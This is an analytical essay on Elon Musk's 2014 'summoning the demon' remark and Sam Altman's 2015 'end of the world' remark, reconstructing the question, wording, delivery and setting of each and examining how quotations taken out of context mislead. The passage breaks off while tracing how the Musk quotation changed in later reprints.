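# Technology executives' offhand remarks about AI risk and the contexts they were taken from

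## What are these remarks, and what counts as their context?

Two remarks about artificial intelligence, both made on stage by technology executives, are still quoted. On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". In June 2015 Sam Altman said at a conference held by Airbnb, the home-rental company, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Both are offhand remarks, meaning unscripted comments, usually made in answer to a question, that the speaker has not carefully worked out. Musk was replying to an audience member, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). Altman was talking with an Airbnb engineering executive in an on-stage interview. Weinberger wrote it up the same day in *The head of Silicon Valley's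 most important startup farm says we're in …* (2015).

People still quote the two lines, often to prove opposite things. Some readers see proof of hypocrisy, which is claiming or implying a moral standard that one's own conduct fails to meet, so as to seem better than one is. Others see proof of sincerity, which is saying what one believes, whether or not one acts on it. Both groups infer what a speaker was thinking from a few spoken words.

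Readers trust quotations rather easily. *Quote … Unquote* (2006), a conference paper on argument in Dutch newsmagazines, reviews research on this. Printed quotations seldom reproduce speech word for word, because writers select some aspects and drop or distort others. Yet quotation marks signal an exact copy of the speaker's words and suggest a faithful account of the speaker's intentions too. One of the paper's cases resembles the charge of hypocrisy against Altman and Musk. In 2005 a magazine writer remarked that Bill Clinton seemed to have turned his mind purely to the great issues, and quoted him as saying during an election campaign that he was apparently the only person in the country who admired both candidates. The writer then added that Clinton had gone on to recommend a vote for John Kerry, which made Clinton look like a pretender. But Clinton had never claimed to stand above party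 politics; the writer made that claim for him, and the quotation made it look like Clinton's own.

Macagno, in *Reporting and Interpreting Intentions in Defamation Law*, holds that quoting a person's own words is the most effective way to establish their commitments, the positions others can hold them to. He adds that this is also why people distort quotations to attribute a scandalous position to someone they want to discredit.

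These two conference remarks still matter ten years later because both speakers went on to found AI companies. In December 2015 Altman and Musk, with several others, announced OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and Musk has since founded a second AI company, xAI. What the two men believe about the dangers of AI now bears on whether anyone should trust them to build it.

### The speakers and the debate in 2014–15

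Neither man ran an AI company when he spoke. Musk was chief executive of the electric carmaker Tesla and the rocket maker SpaceX, as Kedmey (2014) noted in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Altman headed Y Combinator, which invests small sums in very young companies and, he told the Airbnb audience, can wait decades for a return. So he spoke of "great companies" as an investor in other people's firms. OpenAI was founded six months after Altman's remarks and about fourteen months after Musk's.

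Worry about advanced AI was then spreading from a small academic circle to the newspapers. In the spring of 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking published an essay on the technology's two-sided nature, which started arguments about whether robots would enslave people, according to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, published that autumn. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more capable than human beings might pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and that people might get no second chance to correct it. Writers in this field use the term existential risk for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that began work in 2014, had a small grant programme for AI safety research,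 which is work on making AI systems do what people intend and on preventing severe harm from them. Altman suggested in the same interview that the United States government might spend $100 billion on such research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, calculated for the institute's website that this was four orders of magnitude more than the institute's programme, which implies a programme of around $10 million. Musk had likened AI to nuclear weapons on Twitter before he spoke at MIT. All of this concerned machines that nobody had built, and ChatGPT was still eight years away.

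### Quoting out of context

Every quotation takes words out of their context, so doing that is not wrong in itself. In "Quoted out of context" (2005), the communication scholar Matthew McGlone identified the fault as *contextomy*, selective excerpting that distorts what the speaker or writer meant. The quoter leaves out nearby phrases that would have made the intention clear. The journalist Milton Mayer had coined the word, modeling it on terms for surgical removal, to describe the methods of Julius Streicher, whose Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* printed clipped passages of the Talmud so that they seemed to recommend greed and murder.

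McGlone also gives a much milder and more familiar example. Martin Luther King said in 1963 that he dreamed his four children would one day live in a nation that judged them not "by the color of their skin but by the content of their character". Ronald Reagan borrowed the phrase in a 1986 radio address, which Popular Information's *Martin Luther King Jr. said more than 35 words* reproduces, to explain that his administration opposed racial quotas because it wanted a society that judged people this way. The words are King's, but Reagan left out the dream and the "one day", so King's hope for his children's future became a description of how policy ought to work in 1986.

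This borrowing was part of a wider effort. *Claiming Martin Luther King, Jr. for the Right* (Polletta and Maresca, 2021) traces how Republicans in the early 1980s fought other Republicans to make King's birthday a federal holiday, and so distinguished a conservative position on race from the old southern opposition to civil rights. The victory then helped them roll back affirmative action. Popular Information calls the resulting picture of King false, because he would have opposed the policies that Reagan invoked him to support. But History News Network's *Debate swirls over Martin Luther King's monumental 'content of their character' quote* reports that people on both sides of the affirmative action dispute quote the sentence and disagree about what it means. So a charge of contextomy has to do more than point out the missing words. It also needs an argument, with evidence of what the speaker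 meant.

Misquotation is different because it changes the words themselves. *Wrenching from Context* (Walton and Macagno, 2009) gives the example of the radio host Rush Limbaugh, who claimed that Barack Obama had told Americans not to expect their homes to gain 10 or 20 percent "over our lifetimes ever again". Obama had in fact warned against assuming that prices would rise by 20, 30 or 40 percent *every year*, so the misquotation turned a sensible caution about a housing bubble into a prediction of permanent stagnation.

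*Familiar Misquotations*, from Fallacy Files, defines a misattribution as a quotation credited to the wrong speaker, though the words may be exact. Walton and Macagno's paper contains a good example. In 1989, newspapers reported that Vice-President Dan Quayle, back from a tour of Latin America, regretted not having studied Latin harder at school. The story came from Congresswoman Claudine Schneider, who had told it to a gathering of Republicans and then admitted it was a joke. Walton and Macagno treat the case as quotation out of context because the newspapers left out that it was a joke. But by their own account Quayle never said the sentence, so it is also a misattribution.

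Their use of the case stretches McGlone's definition, which concerns linguistic context, the words on either side of a quotation. In the Quayle story, the sentence was repeated in full but without its setting, a comic anecdote told to friends. A quotation can be complete and correctly attributed and still mislead. Remarks made aloud to an audience need the broader definition, so in this report quoting out of context means repeating real words without surroundings that would change how they are understood.

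That definition does not require bad faith. Walton and Macagno do treat the practice as a deceptive tactic for attributing to an opponent a commitment he never made, and sometimes it plainly is. In the 1996 presidential campaign, a Republican press aide quoted Al Gore as saying that there was no proven link between smoking and lung cancer. Gore had been describing what some tobacco company scientists would claim "with a straight face", and had gone on to say that smoking does cause lung cancer. It is hard to cut a sentence like that by accident. Other cases are more ambiguous. In a 2010 talk on carbon emissions, Bill Gates said that the world population was heading for nine billion and that better vaccines and health care could lower "that" by 10 or 15 percent. He meant that the population would grow by less, but some people concluded that he wanted to kill a billion human beings. Fallacy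 Files harshly criticizes those who spread this claim, but concedes that Gates was less clear than he should have been and that some of them may have been honestly confused.

A third problem arises when the original sentence was ambiguous. Gore told CNN in 1999 that in Congress he "took the initiative in creating the Internet", and critics turned this into a claim to have invented it. Walton and Macagno call his statement ambiguous and allow that it could perhaps carry that implication. Quoting it alone turned a possible implication into a flat assertion. Altman's line, half doom and half business forecast, can be distorted in the same way, and restoring the context may not settle which half he meant.

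Offhand remarks are especially exposed to this because the speaker is trying out a thought and has not guarded the wording. The Dutch politician Wim Kok once wondered aloud, in a speech at the opening of an academic year, whether the country might have a national service in social welfare, similar to military service. The next day a newspaper ran a seven-column headline saying that Kok wanted forced labour. "It was just an idea," he complained. Vice-President Dick Cheney's case is similar but less innocent. He said in a television interview in March 2003 that Saddam Hussein had "reconstituted nuclear weapons". Fallacy Files argues that he meant a weapons programme, because elsewhere in the interview he had spoken of Iraq's *pursuit* of such weapons. The claim that Iraq had reconstituted a programme was probably false too. Cheney's office got a correction appended to one newspaper column that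 used the line, but the line kept spreading.

American libel law has a test for misquotation that is also useful outside court. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that deliberately altering an interviewee's words is not libel unless it materially changes their meaning, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* explains. The test also applies to quotations whose words are unaltered. The Court observed that "an exact quotation out of context can distort meaning", a remark that American Journalism Review's *The Press & the Law* found ominous for the press. That remark later counted against ABC, which had broadcast a genuine clip of a preacher named Price talking about great wealth, when in the sermon he had been speaking of a hypothetical man. An appeals court held that the broadcast should be compared with what Price's words had meant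 in the sermon, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported.

Without the legal details, this is a test anyone can apply to a quotation. If a fair reader would understand the sentence the same way with its context restored, the cut was harmless, however short the excerpt.

### The six parts of context

For a remark made on a stage, the surroundings come in six parts: the question asked, the neighbouring sentences, the delivery, the audience, the speaker's position at the time, and the date. An invented case shows what each contributes. Suppose a newspaper prints this sentence:

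"I would never let my own children swim in that lake."

The woman who said it managed the town's indoor pool at the time. She said it in March 1998, laughing, at the annual dinner of a winter swimming club. She and the other members swam in the lake every week. Somebody had asked whether children should be allowed to join the New Year's Day swim. Her next words were, "Not before they've done forty lengths at my place, anyway." Years later she became head of the regional water board, and in 2006 a sewage spill closed the lake.

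| Missing part | What the sentence seems to mean without it |
|---|---|
| The question | She is against children swimming there in any season. The question was about one freezing morning. |
| The neighbouring sentences | The ban is absolute. Her next words turn it into a condition, and a plug for her pool. |
| The delivery | She is giving a grave safety warning. The laugh marks it as teasing. |
| The audience | She is alerting the public to a danger. Her listeners all swam in the lake and knew that she did too. |
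| The speaker's position at the time | A water official is admitting that the water is bad. She ran a swimming pool and had no official knowledge of the lake. |
| The date | She is talking about the sewage spill, or covering it up. The spill was eight years away. |

Some parts of the context are easier to recover than others. A full transcript preserves the question and the neighbouring sentences. Delivery can be recovered only from a recording or from the account of someone who was in the room. The audience, the speaker's position and the date may not come up in what was said, but readers can usually look them up.

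Readers can also lose sight of a speaker's position and the date of a remark without anyone cutting a word. The newspaper could reprint its 1998 article unchanged in 2006, and readers would take the sentence for a confession by the head of the water board. Similarly, from December 2015, a reader who knew Altman and Musk as founders of an AI laboratory could easily suppose that they had made their earlier remarks in that role.

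Restoring missing context does not always help the speaker. If a recording showed that the pool manager was not laughing, the comfortable reading of her sentence would be much weaker and the gloomy one more plausible.

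## What did Elon Musk say at MIT in October 2014, and in what setting?

Musk made his remark at an aerospace event, more than an hour into a session that was mostly about rockets and Mars. MIT's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics held a three-day symposium from 22 to 24 October 2014 to mark its centenary. Veterans of the Apollo programme debated whether NASA or private companies should take people to Mars, and MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* describes human settlement of Mars as a recurring theme of the symposium. On the last day, Jaime Peraire, the head of the department, interviewed Musk on stage. MIT streamed the symposium live and put the recording of Musk's session on its website.

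The session lasted about an hour and a half, according to a same-day account, SpacePolicyOnline's *Elon Musk: Lipstick or a Colony on Mars?* Peraire asked the questions for roughly half of that time, and audience members, many of them students, asked them for the rest. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola*, which mistook the interviewer for MIT's president, gives the length as 80 minutes. Musk's answer about AI starts at about 1 hour 7 minutes in the video, well into the audience's half. Vice's *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence Is an 'Existential Threat' to Humanity* places it in the final moments of the question period, which is a little loose, since at least ten minutes remained on either estimate of the length.

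Much of the session was playful. Musk said he was in favour of cosmetics, then asked with a grin whether people would rather have lipstick or a colony on Mars. He said that shipping Martian resources back to Earth would make no sense even if they were pallets of crack cocaine. When somebody raised one-way trips, he asked whether that meant "one way and you die" or one way with fresh supplies. He also gave sober technical answers. SpaceX was about to try landing a rocket booster on a floating platform, and he put the chance of success on the next flight at 50 percent at best. He put the chance of at least one success in the next twelve months at 80 to 90 percent.

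Musk also described a colony on Mars as "insurance" against human extinction, MIT News reports. So his later answer ranking the threats to humanity was a less abrupt change of subject than it seems when printed alone.

### The question

The Daily Dot printed the question in full. The questioner called AI "possibly the biggest gamechanger ever" and asked whether Musk had "any plans to enter the field of artificial intelligence", what he thought of it in general, and whether it was "even close to being ready for primetime". Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage* has the first part in the same words and omits the rest. Strange's (2014) Mashable report, *We are 'summoning the demon' with AI*, and Vice mention only a request for Musk's thoughts, which fits the second part. The Daily Dot is the only source for the wording of the third part.

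Musk answered only the middle part of the question and never said whether he would enter the field. The questioner had asked what "you" might do, referring to Musk's own business plans, but Musk replied with what "we" should do, meaning people in general.

The shorter version of the question makes this easy to miss. If Musk was asked only whether he planned to go into AI, "I think we should be very careful" sounds like a polite no. But the full question had just asked for his general opinion, and this was his reply. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against ‘summoning the demon’ of AI* opened by calling AI a technology that Musk "wants nothing to do with". He had not said that, and he was already an investor in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build an artificial brain, as Live Science pointed out at the time. His answer contained no promise to stay out of AI that he could have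 broken by later helping to found OpenAI.

"We're summoning" is in the present tense, so Musk thought the process had begun. He gave no date and no hint of how long it would take, though the remark is sometimes treated as a forecast.

### The answer, sentence by sentence

Musk began by saying that "we should be very careful about artificial intelligence". If he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", he said, "it's probably that". He ranked AI above other threats without saying how dangerous any of them were. Someone can believe that AI is the most likely cause of human extinction and still think extinction is unlikely. Musk had given percentages for his rocket landings, but he gave none for AI.

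Musk repeated that people needed to be very careful. He said he was "increasingly inclined to think" that AI called for "some regulatory oversight", "maybe" at both the national and international level, "just to make sure that we don't do something very ...". His wording suggests that he had not fully made up his mind. In this answer, he did not say what the regulators would do, mention a ban, a pause or a licence, or call for the research to stop.

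Up to this point, Musk hedges nearly every sentence, with "I think", "if I had to guess", "probably", "maybe" or "some". His sentence about the biggest existential threat starts with a guess and ends with a "probably", so it is odd that Kedmey wrote that he had warned "in no uncertain terms" that AI could be that threat.

It fits the next sentence much better, which Musk said without qualification: "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He reminded his listeners of the stories about "the guy with the pentagram, and the holy water", who is "sure he can control the demon", and said it "doesn't work out". Strange also noticed the shift, calling the first half of the answer reasonable and prudent before introducing the demon remark with "But then…".

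The wording of Musk's answer is fairly certain. Several outlets printed transcripts, though Salon (2014) and The Daily Dot both credit TechCrunch for theirs. Live Science, whose reporter photographed Musk at the event, differs from them in small words ("If I were to guess", "all those stories"), so it probably made its own transcript. The demon sentence is the same in all of them, apart from "we're" or "we are" and an "I mean" at the start of Salon's version. Only The Register (2014) changes the meaning of the answer. It has "Increasingly scientists think" where the others have Musk himself increasingly inclined to think, which presents his own leaning as expert opinion. This is almost certainly a mishearing, since the TechCrunch and Live Science transcripts agree on the other wording.

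### What the demon stands for

The man in the story has taken the right precautions and is confident in them. In folklore, a pentagram, or five-pointed star, confines a spirit or keeps it out, and holy water drives demons away. In Goethe's *Faust*, the devil gets into the scholar's study because one corner of the pentagram on the threshold is badly drawn. Musk named no particular story, but he relied on his listeners to know how such stories go.

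The summoner in Musk's image has a plan to control the demon, using a pentagram and holy water, but no good reason to trust it. Vice missed this when it summed up the image as a demon "summoned without a plan to control it". Applied to AI, the worry is that people will build something very powerful, sincerely believe that their safeguards will hold, and be wrong. This is more specific than a complaint that AI researchers are reckless, and more awkward to answer, because a developer can't show that its safeguards will work just by listing them.

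The only part of the demon comparison Musk spelled out was the summoner's mistake. He said nothing about what an AI would want, though a listener could easily infer malice from the word "demon." The phrase "enslaving humanity," which Digital Trends used in its summary of his call for oversight, is in none of the transcripts. Vice linked his view to Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*, which Musk had recommended in August. Daniel Dewey, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, called the danger "extinction by side-effect," meaning that people die because they are in the machine's way, which requires no malice. If Musk had this in mind, the demon was a slightly unfortunate comparison, since demons generally do mean harm.

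It is harder to settle whether Musk was predicting disaster, though there is a plausible case that he was. He said that we *are* summoning the demon, without an "if", and that in stories where someone tries to control the demon, it "doesn't work out". Taken strictly, the analogy implies that we should not build AI at all, and that regulation would make no difference if we did.

But a moment earlier Musk had asked for such a regulator, "just to make sure" that people did nothing foolish, and it would be odd to ask for this if he thought the outcome was fixed. The demon also comes straight after "something very foolish", and in Salon's version "I mean" joins the two, as if Musk were explaining what sort of foolishness he meant. The man with the pentagram therefore seems better read as an example of what oversight is supposed to prevent. Still, the image is gloomier than the argument, and a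 person who hears only the demon may picture a more fatalistic Musk than the one who had just recommended some oversight.

### Delivery, and what came next

Strange reported that Musk's expression suddenly turned very serious as he began to answer. The talk fell a week before Halloween, and the Daily Dot had fun with the story but still called the answer grave. Scripps News also wrote of a "grave warning".

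The audience still laughed. Salon marks laughter after "Doesn't work out", though the other transcripts omit it. Musk told the pentagram story the way people tell funny stories, with a "he's like — Yeah" in the middle and a short, dry ending, and the audience had also laughed at his lipstick line. The laughter is evidence that they found the hapless magician funny, but it reveals little about how Musk felt about AI, and none of the reports mentions a grin this time.

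Someone then jokingly asked whether this meant no HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be going to Mars. "HAL 9000 would be easy," Musk replied. He compared HAL to "a puppy dog" and said he was imagining something "way more complex" that would "put HAL 9000 to shame".

People who quote the remark usually leave out this exchange, which clarifies what Musk meant. He was talking about future AI, since nothing in 2014 came close to HAL. He also compared that AI with HAL in terms of complexity, saying HAL would be "easy." This fits the reading of the demon as a problem of control, in which the danger grows with the power of the AI one is trying to control.

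The next questioner asked how SpaceX planned to make use of telecommunications. According to Business Insider, Musk replied, "I'm sorry could you repeat the question?" and said he had been "thinking about the AI thing for a second". Live Science also reports that he asked her to repeat the question because he was caught up in thinking about AI, and Strange reports that he stumbled for a bit and admitted he was still pondering the matter. These accounts support the claim that Musk was distracted, but the lapse was brief. Although he said "a second", Business Insider wrote that he lost concentration for "a few minutes", and its headline described him as frozen on stage.

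Strange offered this lapse as proof that Musk had been serious. It is some evidence, since people don't normally miss the next question because they are still thinking about a joke they just made. Musk might have exaggerated his distraction for the audience, or missed the question for a more ordinary reason and used this as an excuse. But together with the change in his expression and his refusal to let the HAL reference stand as a joke, the lapse makes it considerably more likely that he was serious than that he was joking.

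### How offhand was it?

An audience member asked Musk about AI at MIT, though he had not been invited to speak on that subject. His answer was loosely phrased, as if he were thinking aloud. A reader commenting under Strange's article estimated that his remarks about demons took up about one minute of a talk lasting an hour and 23 minutes.

Those who came for the space discussion paid little attention to Musk's remark about the demon. SpacePolicyOnline mentioned it in parentheses, in a closing list of other topics, between space elevators and a student's attempt to build a hyperloop, the high-speed tube transport that Musk had proposed. MIT News left it out but covered a panel on autonomous vehicles, at which MIT professor Jonathan How asked when people would be willing to hop in the back seat and let the system drive.

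Musk was worried about AI before the talk, although that evening's headlines made the concern look newer. He had joined the advisory board of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk several months earlier, as CSER noted when it posted the passage on its website. The phrase "existential threat" comes from that field. He had been following the subject as an investor and a reader, and Scripps News found him "pretty consistent" about it. When he told the MIT audience that AI was probably the biggest threat, he was very likely repeating an opinion he already held. He was less sure about regulation, by his own account.

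The demon comparison seems improvised, and it may be the part of the answer Musk had thought about least. In June, when CNBC asked about his investments in AI, he brought up the *Terminator* films. In August he compared AI with nuclear weapons, and in October he spoke of a man with a pentagram. He used a different comparison each time to express the same worry, so there is little reason to think he had worked this one out beforehand.

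## What did Sam Altman say in June 2015, and in what setting?

Altman made his remark on Thursday 4 June 2015, just over seven months after Musk's, at a conference for software developers in San Francisco. Several reporters covered Musk's answer at MIT, and together they recorded the question, his wording and his facial expression. Altman's remark became known through a short Business Insider article by Matt Weinberger, who also photographed the interview.

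The interview took place on Thursday, 4 June, some time before five in the afternoon in San Francisco. Weinberger wrote only that Altman was speaking "today", but the Indian edition of Business Insider stamped the article 5:39 a.m. on 5 June, when it was just after 5 p.m. on 4 June in San Francisco. *Airbnb Opens Data, Machine Learning Code* (2015), a news report dated that Thursday, describes announcements at the conference in the morning.

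### The stage

The conference was OpenAir, an annual event according to the Los Angeles Times' *Diversity takes center stage at Airbnb's annual tech conference* (2016). *When Online and Offline Worlds Intersect* (2016), the announcement of the next year's conference, gives the 2015 theme as "scaling human connection". Like Musk, Altman was speaking at an event that was not about the dangers of AI.

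But his subject was closer to the topic of the event than Musk's had been. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Airbnb used it, and that morning the company released a package of its own machine-learning code for anyone to use. Mike Curtis, Airbnb's vice president of engineering, announced the release and also interviewed Altman. (The caption to Weinberger's photograph gives Curtis's title as chief technology officer, but Weinberger's own text and Airbnb's website give it as vice president of engineering.) Many of the developers in the room probably thought of machine learning as a tool for their jobs.

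Altman was speaking with Curtis, an Airbnb executive, at Airbnb's own conference. Y Combinator, which Altman ran, had funded Airbnb at the start, and the company had become one of its best-known successes. Altman told the audience that people "used to make fun of us for funding Airbnb all the time". Curtis had no obvious reason to press his guest, so the conference was a comfortable place to say something outrageous.

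### The question and the delivery

Weinberger wrote that Altman spoke "with the prompting of" Curtis, but he printed none of Curtis's questions. This is the largest gap in the record, because without the question readers can't tell which half of Altman's remark was his answer and which was an aside. If Curtis asked what kinds of start-up Altman wanted to fund, the great companies were the answer and the end of the world was a dark aside. If he asked whether Altman shared the growing worry about AI, the reverse is true.

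Weinberger put the line under the words "On the growing artificial intelligence market", which slightly favours the first possibility. The evidence is weak because he wrote the label himself and may have chosen it to suit the quotation rather than to record what Curtis asked. Two days later Galef wrote that Altman "brought up" his concerns about AI, as if nobody had asked, but Galef was working from Weinberger's article, so his wording isn't independent evidence of how the subject arose.

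Altman's delivery is just as hard to establish. Weinberger, who was there, wrote that Altman was "on fire", by which he meant that Altman had thoughts on everything from the end of the world to coal plants. Weinberger doesn't mention a smile, a pause or laughter from the audience. He warned readers that some of Altman's ideas "may sound a little bit out there", but he was describing the ideas rather than Altman's tone.

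Later writers have been more confident about his tone. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judged that the line was "at least partially in jest". TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* says Altman "joked", and Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* says he was speaking "informally". None of them claims to have been in the room or describes how the audience reacted. They may well be right, but they are interpreting his words, whereas Strange's description of Musk's expression at MIT was an observation.

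### Two wordings

Two versions of the remark are in circulation. Weinberger gives the shorter one, and TechRadar uses the shorter one in its headline and the longer one in the article.

| Part of the remark | Weinberger | TechRadar's longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "AI will" | "I think that AI will" |
| Hedges | "probably most likely" | "probably, most likely, sort of" |
| Prediction | "lead to the end of the world" | the same |
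| Turn | "but in the meantime" | the same words, starting a new sentence |
| Companies | "there'll be great companies" | "there will be great companies created with serious machine learning" |

Tom's Guide also prints the longer version, without the "that", beside an embedded YouTube video. Neither outlet says it made a transcript, but the longer version is very probably the one that matches the recording. People who repeat a quotation tend to trim it, and they would have little reason to add "sort of", which weakens the line, or "created with serious machine learning", which is clumsy and rather technical and spoils the punchline.

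It is less obvious why Weinberger's version is shorter. He doesn't seem to have tidied up Altman's speech much, though reporters often do. Elsewhere in the article he leaves in a stray "like" and a "kind of", and he quotes Altman as starting a sentence with "This secret to our success", almost certainly a slip for "The". These details suggest that he missed a few words while typing quickly during a live interview, rather than cutting them to sharpen the line.

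The missing words matter a little, because Weinberger's version makes the gloomy prediction sound more certain than it was and describes the companies less specifically. It would probably still pass the *Masson* test for altered quotations, since a fair reader gets the same gloomy prediction followed by the same cheerful one.

### "Probably, most likely, sort of"

"Probably" and "most likely" both mean that the chance is above half, and using both barely changes the estimate. They sound like two tries at the same phrase by someone choosing his words as he speaks, which is common in conversation but looks odd in print.

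"Sort of" makes a description looser without changing the probability. Someone who calls a dinner party "sort of a disaster" means that "disaster" doesn't quite fit. In Altman's sentence, it might apply to "lead to", meaning that AI would be one cause among several, or to "the end of the world", meaning something terrible but short of that. It might also be a verbal habit with no meaning. The sentence alone doesn't show which reading is right. Weinberger's version omits "sort of", so a reader who has only that version has no way to consider these readings.

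The short version also leaves out "I think", which marks the sentence as Altman's opinion, though anyone would presumably have taken a prediction about the end of the world as opinion anyway.

Even with all these hedges restored, Altman said that AI was more likely than not to bring about the end of the world, or something like it. Musk had made a weaker claim, since he only ranked the threats. Altman's words were therefore more pessimistic than Musk's, although reporters described Musk as grave.

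Musk also stopped hedging when he got to the demon, whereas Altman hedged only in the first half of his remark, about the end of the world. He said without qualification that there *will be* great companies. An investor could say that with some confidence in 2015, and one would also expect it from someone who had thought a good deal about companies and was guessing about the apocalypse. Altman was not new to the subject of AI risk, however. He published an essay that year on why people should fear machine intelligence, which *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces.

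### The great companies

The short version doesn't specify what kind of companies Altman meant, so he can sound indifferent to the end of the world as long as business is good. In the longer version, the companies would be "created with serious machine learning". This makes the remark less flippant, because Altman was at least describing how the companies would come about. It doesn't make him look much better to a critic, who can point out that the same technology was supposed to produce both the fortunes and the catastrophe.

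The remark can also be read more gently. Altman said "AI" in the first half and "machine learning" in the second. Engineers in 2015 often used "machine learning" for techniques they already had and "AI" for more capable machines that might come later. If he was making that distinction, he was contrasting a distant danger with a useful tool available now, and "in the meantime" meant the time before the danger arrived. The setting fits this reading, given what Curtis had released that morning. But people also used the two terms interchangeably, and one unscripted sentence is weak evidence that Altman was choosing his terms carefully.

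Linternaute's *L'IA mènera probablement à la fin du monde* (2026) reports that some people conclude from the line that Altman would destroy the world so long as there was wealth to create. The "but" gives that reading some support, since it presents the companies as a consolation of sorts, and it is fair to find that callous or funny. However, "in the meantime" only describes when the companies would exist. Altman didn't say that they would make up for the end of the world, or that anyone should accept the one for the sake of the other.

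Altman also gave no date, so "the meantime" could be ten years or a hundred. Elsewhere in the interview, he cited Y Combinator's "four or five" investments in nuclear power, a market that might take two or three decades to mature, as an example of its patience. This is some evidence that he probably wasn't predicting the end of the world in the 2020s, though he could still have been predicting it for later.

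### What stood around the line

Weinberger introduced his article's main list as "some of [Altman's] most choice thoughts". Each of its seven items has a label and a line or two from Altman. Only the first two are about AI. The others cover Y Combinator's patience, coal and nuclear power, ideas that people wrongly dismiss as stupid, how to spot determination in a founder, and why co-founders fighting during their interview is a bad sign.

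The remark was already an excerpt when it first appeared, because Weinberger picked the striking lines and left out whatever Altman said between them. If Altman explained how AI might end the world, or took the remark back a moment later, the article wouldn't show it. The list may not follow the order of the conversation either, so the items next to the AI line may not be what he said just before and after it. They still show what else was on his mind that day.

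The second item is closest in subject to the remark. Altman said that if he were Barack Obama, he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to research and development on AI safety. This makes it hard to read the first item as fatalism, because people don't recommend spending $100 billion to prevent something they think is inevitable. The "probably" in the first item looks more like a forecast of what would happen if people carried on as they were.

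But the $100 billion was also an offhand remark. Altman qualified it with a "maybe", and Weinberger reports no time period or explanation of what the money would buy. It was public money, which Altman had no power to spend. The size of the sum could show how seriously he took the danger, or it could be the kind of round number people pick when they imagine being president. The remark is decent evidence that he thought the problem worth working on, but not a good measure of how much he worried.

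In the same item, Weinberger reports that Altman had recently invested in a company doing "AI safety research". He quotes only those three words and names neither the company nor the amount. The investment changes the meaning of the remark more than the $100 billion does, because Altman was describing something he had done. It also blurs the split between doom and business, because he was treating protection against the end of the world as something a company might do and an investor might fund. A safety company could therefore be one of the great companies.

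The article's headline quoted Altman on a "mega-bubble" that "won't last forever", not on AI or safety. He argued that cheap money from the United States government had inflated every market in the country, so people should stop worrying about the relatively small technology sector. "It boggles my mind that we have all indulged in this collective delusion," he said.

Readers who see the bubble remark first will probably take the AI remark less literally, because Altman will seem fond of large, gloomy pronouncements. In both remarks, something enormous is going wrong and technology companies do rather well out of it. This similarity supports those who think the AI remark reflects a habit of putting things in the most startling way. But Altman evidently meant the bubble remark, even though it was startling. He said that we were "definitely" in a bubble, without the "sort of" he used about AI,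 and he gave a serious economic argument for the claim.

The headline also shows that in June 2015, the Y Combinator head's claim that there was a bubble seemed like bigger news than his prediction about the end of the world. Weinberger did put the AI line at the top of his list, so he knew it was a good quote.

Altman's remark about power stations is the most tempting to connect with AI. He was explaining why people would rather live next to a coal plant than a nuclear one. He said they are "more sensitive to theatrical extreme risk" than to the "boring, slow, plodding" kind. Lung disease from coal smoke is the greater danger, but it "doesn't feel as dramatic as dying in a nuclear meltdown".

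Altman's comment about people being dazzled by the dramatic was about coal and nuclear power, and nothing in Weinberger's article shows him applying it to AI. The article therefore gives no support for reading his remark about the end of the world as mockery of people's fear of AI, or as a deliberate use of drama to sway an audience.

The comparison also fails on his own terms. He complained that people overrate the danger of a reactor because a meltdown is spectacular, even though one is very unlikely. But he had called the AI catastrophe probable. If he meant that, his point about reactors doesn't apply to AI. It applies only if we assume that the "probably" wasn't serious, which is what the comparison was supposed to show.

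Altman's remarks reflected his position as an investor. Y Combinator had money in nuclear power when he defended it, and he had just put money into AI safety when he recommended that a president do the same on a vastly larger scale. This doesn't mean he was insincere, since people generally invest in what they believe in.

Two days after the interview, Galef wrote about it in a post for the Future of Life Institute. He copied the AI line and the $100 billion item but left out the bubble, the power stations and the quarrelling founders. Without the surrounding items, the remark looks like a plain warning, and Galef took it for one. He wrote that Altman "didn't pull any punches" and joked that it might be time to run Altman-for-president advertisements. His headline was about the investment in safety research. He also described Altman's concern as "AI value alignment", the problem of making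 an AI's goals match those of humans, but that phrase does not appear in Weinberger's article.

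## How have the two quotations changed as they were repeated?

Galef copied Altman's words exactly, but few later writers have been as careful with either quotation. Journalists began changing Musk's remark in the first reports from the MIT symposium, where they replaced "demon" with "devil", put the end of his story into the past tense and named the wrong man as the interviewer. Writers changed Altman's remark later, mostly after ChatGPT had made him famous.

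The difference probably comes from how the remarks got into print. Several reporters wrote down Musk's answer themselves, and according to Emerj, an AI research and publishing company, The Washington Post and others published their stories before MIT's video went online. They had no recording to check against, but anyone quoting Altman could copy from Weinberger. Emerj adds that MIT's video has had far fewer views than many of the articles about it, so most people who know the demon remark have probably never heard Musk make it.

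### From the demon to the devil

Musk ended his pentagram story with "Doesn't work out". Fox News, which drew on the Post's report, has "Didn't work out". Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, a copy of an article from The Independent, has the same ending as Fox News. The change of tense turns a rule about such plans into a report of how the old stories ended, but the moral is the same. The variant is mainly useful for tracing copies, since an article with "didn't" may well derive from the Post's. International Business Times printed "summoning a demon" that week, and Digital Trends has "summing the demon". Both changes are also harmless.

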